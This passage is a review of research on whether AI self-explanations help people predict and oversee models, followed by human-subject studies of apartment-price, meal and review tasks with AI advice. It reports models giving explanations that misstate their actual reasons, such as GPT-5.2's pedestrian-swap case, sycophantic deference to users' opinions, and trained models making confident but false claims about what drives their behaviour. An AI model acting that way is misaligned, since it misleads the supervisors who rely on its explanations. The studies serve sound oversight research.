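| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

All 18 models had a positive NSG, and the table includes the lowest and highest values. The very small models did worst, but among the commercial models Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between size and NSG.

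NSG alone does not show how many predictions an explanation corrects. An improvement in accuracy from 60% to 72% and one from 90% to 93% both give an NSG of 30%, but the first adds 12 correct predictions per 100 and the second only 3, a difference a supervisor would notice.

The averages also combine very different results. NSG was 42.8% for the diabetes questions and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, meaning that predictors did better without its explanations of its choices.

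### Where the gain comes from

Weaker predictors gained more. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0 to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the five, improved from 79.4 to 84.2%.

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a model's answer to change. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly expected a different answer 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17.2% to 11.8%. People may not share this tendency. Hong and Roth's students tended to expect the same answer when two questions were almost identical, and people who already expect this have less to gain from an explanation implying that little has changed.

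Mayne and colleagues also tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped, regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude emphasized a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The modified question described an employee with longer service and more education. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when they read its own explanation, and all five were wrong when they read Claude's.

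The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The advantage is consistent but small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, so other models' explanations provided nearly nine tenths of the benefit. The predictors probably learned mostly how language models tend to weigh such facts, rather than how this particular model did.

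### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For ten models, Mayne and colleagues report how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate ranges from 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and is 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

In one of GPT-5.2's cases, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The changed question swapped the men and the women. GPT-5.2 should have continued again under its stated principle, but it chose to swerve, killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. A supervisor who read only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect that the sex of the pedestrians mattered.

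The figure counts every case in which all the predictors were wrong with the explanation, including any they would have got wrong without it, so it overstates how often explanations turn good predictions into bad ones. Some failures are also unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. But Mayne and colleagues estimate that someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for predictors given its explanations. Most of the gap between 35.6% and 100% therefore has some other cause.

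These results are about predicting a model's answers, and those answers were often wrong. The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations improved predictions by 11.9 points for high-confidence answers and by 4.5 points for low-confidence ones. Yet 57% of the high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 68% of the low-confidence ones. Low ratings were rare and may have come from an unusual mix of models and questions, so the 68% figure is less certain. Still, a supervisor could not have separated right answers from wrong ones by noting which explanations made the model easier to predict.

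### Explanations that give away the answer

A predictor can also improve without learning anything about how the model works, because an explanation can give away the model's answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied this problem, called label leakage, in explanations written in ordinary language. In one example, the question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options included passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation was that someone who runs too hard is "likely to be exhausted", so anyone could pick the model's answer without reading the question.

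Leakage is hard to avoid, because a natural explanation often mentions its conclusion. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They do not consider such explanations bad, but wanted to measure what an explanation contributes beyond giving away the answer.

Their predictor was T5, a small language model that they trained to predict another model's outputs. They first gave T5 only the explanation. If it could name the output from that alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated how much the explanation improved T5's predictions over the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two results:

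LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations).

Suppose a test has 100 cases with these results:

| Explanations | Cases | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 | 81 | +0.30 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 5 | 4 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 59 | 85 | +0.26 |

The uncorrected gain of 0.26 comes entirely from explanations that gave the answer away. The corrected score is ½ (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10. A drawback is that the ten non-leaking cases count as much as the other 90. If 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%, and a few unusual cases can change it considerably.

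Mayne and colleagues' test avoids this form of leakage because the predictor already has the answer being explained and must predict a different one.

### Predictors that bypass the explanation

The opposite problem is that a predictor can do well without the explanation. Poché and colleagues gave language models a description of a classifier's task and the names of its categories, but no explanations or examples of its outputs. The language models still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, although the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. To score 0.7, even a model that predicted all of the correct outputs would also have had to predict 40% of the wrong ones. This is probably because the same texts misled both the language models and the classifier.

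Explanations then added little, with three of the four predictors improving slightly and the fourth not improving. Three of the predictors also agreed with each other on about 85% of their predictions. In one test, the classifier sorted short biographies by profession. One explanation method described the category "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it. The average score was 0.712 with either method. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mostly solved the classification task themselves, which is easier than working out what a particular classifier would do. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with texts that were hard to classify, such as comments expressing either anger or annoyance.

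Hiding the category names, so that a predictor has to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1", stops it from relying on what it knows about surgeons or dentists, but it also brings leakage back. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for. It scored higher than every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the classifier decided.

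This criticism does not overturn Mayne and colleagues' result. Their models answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that just worked out the right answer would often have been wrong about the model. They also subtracted the predictors' accuracy without explanations, so if some predictors ignored the explanations, the measured gain would be too small. Poché and colleagues' findings are more of a warning about null results. If a model predictor learns nothing from an explanation, it may already have known what the explanation said, but a person might not.

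### Surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did get a null result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, but with a very different test. They took most of their prompts from real conversations with chatbots, collected 30 responses to each prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour. Claude then edited the prompt in various ways to find the cause.

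In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the numbers 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When Claude renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30. The calculation was the same, so the names had apparently misled Gemma.

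A predictor read such a conversation and a proposed edit, then judged whether the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed it by at least 50 points or by at most 15. They compared predictions made with and without an explanation from the model that had behaved unexpectedly. That model was either Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The five predictors ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

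The explanations did not help the predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both Qwen models on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations, to teach them to explain their behaviour in the same way. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. According to the researchers, the trained models made confident, specific claims about which edits mattered, and these were often wrong. Strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone, so believing these claims was more likely to make their predictions worse.

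A side experiment shows that training taught the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to cite the user's opinion as the reason for its verdict without teaching it when that reason was true. Users described a quarrel and said who they thought was at fault. The model agreed with them, and the researchers then asked it why. Before training, it almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Afterwards, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, but also in 82% of those where it had not.

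Tools that read a model's internal activity did not help the predictor models. Claude Opus 4.8 rated an edit that mattered above one that did not 81% of the time when it saw only the conversation, and 81% of the time with each of three tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 79% to 65% with one of the tools, which describes the activity in words.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. This is plausible because a medical or staff record in Mayne and colleagues' test has between 8 and 13 features, so a predictor can learn a good deal about a similar record from an explanation that names the important ones. A conversation can run to over a thousand words or word fragments, any of which might have set off the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also selected surprising behaviour, which a model may be least able to explain.

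Other explanations fit less well. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, which had an NSG of 29.2% in the first, so differences between the models are probably not the reason. Only the first study let it reason at length before answering, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason in this way, also did well there. Stronger predictors can't explain the null result either, because the weaker ones gained nothing from the untrained explanations. In a smaller test by Mayne and colleagues, on written questions about social stereotypes, NSG was only 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets.

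This remains an inference, because no experiment has changed only the task. If it is right, self-explanations help predict routine decisions about similar cases but help much less with odd behaviour. Help with routine decisions might benefit a supervisor of a hiring or triage system, but most supervisors are there to notice odd behaviour.

### Training models to be predictable

Developers could also train models directly to give explanations that make them predictable. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They planted cues in questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The training then worked as follows:

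1. The model answered each question with the cue and without it.
2. A second model read the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicted the answer without it.
3. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to say openly whether the cue had influenced it, with up to ten attempts.
4. The researchers trained the model to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and to avoid reasoning that did not.

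They scored the predictor both on recognising answers that the cue had changed and on avoiding false alarms about the rest. To get the score, they multiplied the share of changed answers it recognised by the share of unchanged answers it did not flag, then took the square root. A predictor that recognised 64% of the changed answers and did not flag 81% of the others would score √(0.64 × 0.81) = 72%.

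Training raised this score by about 35 points. On one set of logic problems, the share of changed answers that the predictor recognised rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and added that she thought not. Before training, the model answered that she had done nothing wrong. Its reasoning included her opinion but no statement that this had affected the verdict. After training, the model wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, but that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same verdict.

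The training did not make the model less deferential, and Hase and Potts did not intend it to. But a supervisor who reads the new reasoning can see that the verdict depends on the user's opinion and give that verdict less weight. This is one of the few results so far in which making a model more predictable would also make its bad answers easier to recognise.

The improvement was narrow, however. Predictions improved by only about 2 points when the changed questions were ordinary related questions instead of questions with the cue removed, and on two of the four datasets this gain came from the model's answers rather than its reasoning. Training on one kind of change did not help with the other. Training also barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a label marking an option as incorrect. The score rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour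 of an answer. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which influences to train for.

Karvonen and colleagues took a more direct approach by training models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both Qwen models learned to predict themselves about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 predicted them, and they also improved on planted cues not seen in training. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. This suggests that the training taught the model general facts about its behaviour rather than an ability to examine its own internal workings.

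### What a model's gain means for a person

If a model predictor does better when given an explanation, the explanation contains useful information, but a person might not extract it. The predictors processed every word equally thoroughly, and they were trained on much the same kind of text as the models they were predicting. Hong and Roth's model predictors and students often made different guesses. A person who knows less about heart disease than the predictor might gain more from an explanation, or might not understand it.

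NSG also doesn't account for reading time. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the explanations by Qwen 3 models averaged 135 words, and the reasoning behind them averaged 722. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about 34 seconds to read the explanation and three minutes to read the reasoning. The explanations were also a better guide to the models' behaviour than the reasoning was, so a supervisor who is short of time can skip the reasoning on such tasks.

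Suppose a supervisor has an hour to review 100 outputs, and it takes three minutes to check an output and 34 seconds to read an explanation. Without reading explanations, they can check 20 outputs. Reading all 100 explanations takes about 57 minutes, which leaves time for only one check. The explanations would be worth reading only for a few outputs that the supervisor already had some reason to doubt, or if one explanation gave them information about many outputs.

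A supervisor who can run the model may not need to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with such access could answer their test questions by making the edit and looking at the result. Similarly, software could change the applicant's sex in each application to a hiring system and show the supervisor only the applications for which the decision changes. An explanation could still help the supervisor choose which changes to try, but GPT-5.2's account of the self-driving car would not have led them to the one that mattered.

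## The apartment price experiments on prediction and correction

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) measured both how well people predict a system and how well they recognise its errors. The studies of explanations so far measured one or the other, but not both in the same people. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment sale prices with help from a statistical model. The researchers pre-registered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

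### One model shown in four ways

Participants saw the same eight features for every apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, distance to the subway, and distance to a school. They also saw a price from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature it uses by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds the results.

The researchers varied two things. The model used either two of the features or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible (a "clear" model) or hidden (a "black box"). This gave four conditions, and each participant saw only one of them. The two-feature model was:

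price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added coefficients for the other six features. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. With one exception, participants in all four conditions therefore saw the same apartments and prices, and only the presentation of the model differed.

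In experiment 1, participants first practised on ten apartments. They saw the model's price, gave their own, and then learned the actual price. For each of the next 12 apartments, they answered in this order:

1. They guessed what price the model would give. In the clear conditions, they could see the coefficients while guessing.
2. They saw the model's price and rated their confidence in it.
3. They gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for.

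Let m be the model's price, uₘ the participant's guess of it, and uₐ the participant's own estimate. Then

simulation error = |m − uₘ| and deviation = |m − uₐ|.

If the model's price is $1.5 million and someone guesses that it will be $1.4 million, their simulation error is $100,000. If they then give their own estimate of $1.2 million, their deviation is $300,000.

A small deviation from the model's price is good on ordinary apartments, because the model priced those more accurately than people did. On an apartment that the model badly overpriced, a small deviation means the person failed to correct the error. The researchers counted a lower price as a correction whether or not the person understood the model's mistake.

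### Calculating a price without questioning it

The last two apartments had unusual layouts. Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers made up Apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

Anyone who can see the two-feature model can work out its price for apartment 12. Three bathrooms add $1,050,000 and 726 square feet add $726,000. Subtracting $260,000 leaves $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. The formula does not include the number of bedrooms, so the model's price would be the same if the apartment had three bedrooms. A person can therefore predict the model perfectly without noticing that three bathrooms are far too many for one bedroom.

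The eight-feature model includes bedrooms, but it adds a fixed amount for each one. It still adds $350,000 for a third bathroom, however small the apartment is.

Two real apartments from experiment 1 show how misleading this can be. Both had one bedroom and 750 square feet. The first, which participants saw during practice, had one bathroom. The two-feature model priced it at $840,000, and it sold for $849,000. The second, apartment 11, had two bathrooms. The model priced it at $1,190,000, but it sold for $649,000. Other differences may explain why apartment 11 sold for less, but the extra bathroom was clearly not worth the $350,000 the model added for it.

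Psychologists call a related situation the broken-leg problem. A model may predict very well how often someone goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. A supervisor is useful in such cases because they know something the model doesn't use. Participants with the two-feature model were in this position because they could see the number of bedrooms, which the model didn't use.

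### Experiment 1: better prediction, worse correction

The researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. One group priced the apartments without a model. On the ten ordinary apartments, the averages were:

| Model shown | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, clear | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
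| Eight features, clear | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the clear two-feature model predicted its prices best, but they were still off by $132,000 on average. Rounding can account for at most $50,000 of that, so many of them probably estimated the model's price instead of calculating it.

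Predicting the model better did not help people price ordinary apartments. Their own estimates were about as accurate with the clear two-feature model as with either black box. People who had any model were much more accurate than people who had none, but they would have done better still by copying the model's price, which was off by about $165,000 on average.

The researchers had also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the eight-feature black box. They found no significant difference, although people said they were slightly more confident in the clear model.

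For apartment 12, the average estimates in the four conditions ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, all below the model's price of $1.5 million. People without a model gave even lower estimates. The researchers suspect that the model's price acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it.

People who saw a clear model corrected this price less than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003). The researchers had thought the opposite was more likely. The test statistics imply that the average deviation was about $37,000 smaller with a clear model.

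That figure probably understates the difference, because deviation doesn't measure direction. Someone who priced apartment 12 at $1.7 million would have deviated as much as someone who priced it at $1.3 million, although only the second would have corrected the model's mistake.

The same weakness helps explain the results for apartment 11. Deviation did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.38), but people who saw a clear model made larger errors in their own estimates (p < 0.001). Suppose two people see the two-feature model's price of $1.2 million, and one answers $1.0 million and the other $1.4 million. Both deviate from the model's price by $200,000. But the apartment sold for $649,000, so the first is off by $351,000 and the second by $751,000.

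The error in people's own estimates is the better measure for apartment 11 because it uses the actual price. By that measure, people without a model did better than people with one. Apartment 11 was also the only apartment that the two-feature and eight-feature models priced differently, at $1.2 million and $1.1 million respectively. The researchers could therefore compare clear models with black boxes on this apartment, but they couldn't compare two-feature models with eight-feature models.

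### Experiment 2: ordinary American prices

Participants who found New York prices strange may have had little basis for questioning the model. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided all prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them close to typical American levels. This time, they predicted in advance that people would correct clear models less.

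The results were similar to those of experiment 1. The average simulation error was $12,000 for the clear two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 in the other three conditions. People again corrected the price of apartment 12 less when the model was clear (p < 0.001). The implied difference in deviation was about $6,700, or 4.5% of the model's price, compared with 2.5% in experiment 1. For apartment 11, as before, deviation did not differ significantly between clear and black-box models (p = 0.07), but errors were larger with clear models (p = 0.008).

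People were no longer detectably more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, so greater confidence is unlikely to explain the weaker corrections.

### Experiment 3: estimating before seeing the model

In experiment 3, participants priced all 12 apartments before learning there was a model. They then saw each apartment again, with their first estimate and the model's price, and gave a final estimate. They did not have to guess the model's price. The researchers analysed the answers of 999 people, some of whom saw the eight-feature black box labelled "Human Expert". The label made no significant difference to how closely people followed the prices.

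The new procedure let the researchers measure how far people moved towards the model. If u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the final one, then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees the model's prediction of $1.5 million and revises the guess to $1.2 million has moved halfway, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 for both clear models, 0.55 for the two-feature black box and 0.60 for the eight-feature one. The planned comparison was between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, and the difference was not significant.

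On ordinary apartments, people's final estimates were about $12,000 closer to the model's price with the two clear models combined than with the two black boxes combined (p = 0.04). But in experiment 1 the same comparison gave the opposite result, with estimates about $12,000 further from the model's price when the model was clear (p = 0.016). So there is no consistent sign that visible coefficients make people rely more on a model when it is right.

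The earlier tendency to correct clear models less did not appear on the unusual apartments. For apartment 12, the implied difference in deviation fell to about $3,000 (p = 0.85). Judged against experiment 1 alone, this drop could be due to chance, but the larger effect in experiment 2 makes that less likely.

Estimating first may have made people look properly at each apartment before they saw the model. But participants in Experiment 3 also didn't have to guess the model's price, practised on three apartments instead of ten, and could see their own first estimate at the end. The experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered.

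A small trial before experiment 3 suggests that estimating first works only if people have not already learned to predict the model's price. For each apartment, people gave an estimate, saw the model and its price, and then revised their estimate. Those who saw the clear two-feature model soon gave first estimates closer to the model's price, which they had not yet seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the coefficients and were using them to price new apartments.

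This usually helps, since the model is more accurate than people are. But a supervisor who has learned the model's formula may also apply it to an unusual apartment and make the same mistake as the model. Asking for an estimate first probably works best if the supervisor makes it without the formula. Simulatability itself carries this risk, because the easier a model is to learn, the harder it may be to judge independently of it.

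### Experiment 4: a warning about unusual apartments

The last experiment, with 800 new participants, used only the two-feature model. Participants saw the model's price without guessing it first, then gave their own. Half of them also saw the model's coefficients.

Near the end, everyone priced apartment 12 from the earlier experiments and a still stranger invention with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For these two apartments, half of the participants in each group also saw a warning in red. It told them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. The average estimates, in millions of dollars, were:

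| Apartment | Model's price | Clear, no warning | Black box, no warning | Clear, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 350 square feet | 1.1 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates about $110,000 higher for both apartments (p < 0.001). With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and fell to a statistically insignificant $50,000 for the smaller one (p = 0.10).

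The warning lowered estimates in every group, but more when the model was clear. For the larger apartment, it lowered them by $160,000 with the clear model and by $50,000 with the black box. A supervisor who had to choose between seeing the coefficients and getting the warning would have done better with the warning.

In practice, someone has to decide which cases deserve a warning. The researchers suggest training a second model to detect unusual inputs. In experiment 4 they chose which apartments to mark themselves, and the model overpriced both. An automatic detector would also mark some apartments that the model had priced well. If that happened often, people might start to ignore the warnings or lower prices that were right.

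A detector also finds only inputs that look unusual. Apartment 3 in the first three experiments had three bedrooms and two bathrooms, an ordinary layout that would give no reason for a warning. Yet the two-feature model underpriced it by $560,000, which was larger than the error on apartment 11.

### Information overload and other explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the weaker corrections mainly to information overload, by which they mean overload of visual attention rather than memory. The coefficients put more numbers on the screen, so people may be less likely to notice a strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. On this account, the warning worked because it directed people's attention back to the layout, and estimating first worked because people studied each apartment before any coefficients appeared.

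They suggest anchoring added to the effect in experiments 1 and 2. People who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its prediction more accurately, and that guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. When the model overpriced an apartment, a more accurate guess was a higher anchor. People who saw a black box assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low and had a lower anchor. But anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation, because people in experiment 4 made no guess and still corrected the clear model less.

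Some of the evidence fits overload well. The clear eight-feature model put the most numbers on the screen, and people who saw it made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, both in predicting the model and in pricing. They also predicted the model less accurately than people who saw the same model as a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues caution in the first version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that they had not planned this last comparison and that the difference could be due to chance. But the averages in experiment 2 differ in the same direction.

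The results for apartment 12 fit the overload explanation less well. If overload kept people from noticing the layout, visible coefficients should have done more harm with eight features than with two. There was no significant difference of this kind in experiment 1 (p = 0.07) or experiment 2 (p = 0.13). In experiment 4, the clear model had little to take in, only two coefficients and one number to subtract, yet people still corrected it considerably less.

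Surprise might explain the results instead. People who expect the model to allow for the layout are surprised by a price of $1.5 million and may look for a reason, but people who can see that each bathroom adds $350,000 already have a reason, though a bad one. In experiment 3, everyone could compare the model's price with their own estimate, so a high price could surprise people in every condition. In experiment 4, people got an explicit warning that something was unusual.

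This explanation is an inference from the results, and the researchers did not test it. If it is right, the price from the clear eight-feature model, which people found hard to predict, should have surprised them more and led to larger corrections than with the clear two-feature model, whereas overload implies smaller corrections. The tests for apartment 12 do not settle the question.

The warning cannot show which explanation is right, because it should help both people who overlooked the layout and people who saw it but accepted the price anyway. The researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, and they acknowledge that this limits their conclusions about the cause. Eye tracking could help test whether overload is the reason. It probably isn't if people who see the coefficients look at the number of bedrooms as often as others do but still accept the price.

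### How far the results reach

The participants were laypeople who were paid a flat $1.00 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for an accurate estimate. An estate agent with money at stake might notice three bathrooms in a small apartment whatever else was on the screen. A linear model is also far simpler than the systems in most debates about oversight. The results from the black-box conditions may apply better to those systems, since participants could not tell how simple the hidden model was.

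The evidence on correction comes from three apartments, two of them invented. An invented apartment has no actual sale price, so for those two the researchers could measure how far people moved from the model's price but not whether they moved by the right amount. The model overpriced all three apartments because of its large coefficient for bathrooms, so someone who simply marked down every price would have looked like a good supervisor. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people can catch underpricing, or errors that can't be detected from the facts on the screen.

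Despite these results, transparency can still help people find errors. The researchers saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. They were looking for weaknesses in advance, while the participants had to price one apartment after another. A supervisor could likewise study the model beforehand to find where it will fail, then watch for those cases. The researchers also suggest hiding the coefficients until a user asks for them, but they have not tested this.

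The largest gap is that none of the experiments tests whether predicting a model affects how well people correct it. Everyone who used a model in experiments 1 and 2 had to guess what price it would give, and nobody did in experiments 3 and 4. The first two experiments therefore compare ways of presenting a model. They show that the presentation that made the model easiest to predict did not help people correct it, but they do not show that predicting the model made people worse at correcting it. Comparing experiments 1 and 4 would not settle this either, because experiment 4 was shorter and used only the two-feature model.

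To test the effect of predicting, researchers could show everyone the same clear model and ask a random half to guess the price it will give before they see it. If people anchor on their guesses, that half should correct the model's price for apartment 12 less. If working out the model's price makes people think harder about the apartment, that half should correct it more.

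## Predicting the AI's answer compared with making the decision

In the first two apartment price experiments, the same people predicted the model's price and then gave their own. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gave the two tasks to different people. One group predicted what an AI would say about the fat content of a meal. Another group was shown the AI's answer and judged the fat content themselves. If prediction is a good substitute for oversight, an explanation that works better in the first task should also work better in the second.

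### Two ways of explaining a meal

The question for each of 24 photographed meals was whether fat made up at least a stated percentage of its nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong about six of the meals. Each person saw the AI's explanations in one style for half of the meals and in a second style for the other half.

The inductive style showed four photographs of other meals that the AI had rated as similar and whose fat content was known. The deductive style listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either could expose a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which people could discover by comparing the photographs. In another, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

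The 183 people in the prediction group saw the meal, its actual fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 65 people saw the meal, the AI's answer and the explanation, and then gave their own answer. Another 19 saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and 18 worked without the AI.

| Share correct | Example photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
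| Predicting the AI, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI, explanation wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction scores did not favor either style. But when the AI was wrong, people deciding for themselves were right more often with the photographs (p = 0.01). The question had only two possible answers, so everyone who answered wrongly had accepted the AI's mistake. This overreliance occurred 37% of the time with the photographs and 52% with the ingredient lists.

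Overall accuracy in the decision task also barely reflected this difference. The AI was right on about 75 meals in 100, and the figures imply that people made about 74 correct decisions per 100 with photographs and 73 with lists. The totals are close because people with lists accepted slightly more of the AI's correct answers.

The prediction group did not do well at its own task either. These participants knew the actual fat content, so they could have scored about 75% by always predicting that the AI would get it right.

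### Why the prediction task missed the difference

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort. People must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can make a decision by just accepting that answer. The prediction group found the ingredient lists more demanding than the photographs, so people in the decision group may have skipped the lists and trusted the AI. The researchers did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations.

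People's preferences also differed between the tasks. In the prediction group, 62% preferred the AI that showed photographs. In the decision group, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although they caught fewer of its mistakes.

The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as most of the prediction group had, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. But these participants seemed to accept wrong answers more often with the photographs, the opposite of the online result. With so few people, this could easily be due to chance.

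The two tasks differed in information as well as effort, since only the prediction group knew the actual fat content. The experiments also compared only two styles of explanation, although repeating both experiments gave the same main results. The experiments show that prediction scores can fail to reflect a large difference in error detection, but they don't show how often this happens.

The results also do not show that explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation. People were right 74% of the time with explanations and 68% with the AI's answer alone (p = 0.02). Buçinca and colleagues do not break down the 68% by whether the AI was right, so some or all of the gain could have come from people accepting more correct answers. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

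### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

When an AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it will improve their accuracy, even if they never think about the explanation. In an earlier study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They tested whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

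The study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. Participants earned more for accurate answers and learned after each one whether they were right.

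Some participants saw only Marvin's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with Marvin's answer and confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that supported its answer. In all three tasks, people with Marvin's help did better than both Marvin and unaided people, but adding explanations never significantly improved their accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence.

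The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining Marvin's answer made people more accurate when Marvin was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the explanations made people more likely to agree with Marvin in both cases. This finding came from a further analysis and was not one of the study's hypotheses, but a pilot study with beer reviews had shown the same pattern.

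Book reviews were an exception. When Marvin was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of Marvin's mistakes in this task were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed the mistakes and learned to trust Marvin less. In the book task, 30% of participants said they mostly ignored Marvin, compared with 11% in the logic task.

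Marvin's confidence was a good guide to its errors. It was wrong about eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those were among the 25 on which it was least confident. Someone with time to read only half of the reviews carefully could have covered seven errors by choosing those 25. A mental model is supposed to help people choose what to check, and here they could get that help from only one number per review.

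The researchers tried to build on this by having Marvin give reasons for both answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer, and also has to catch the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

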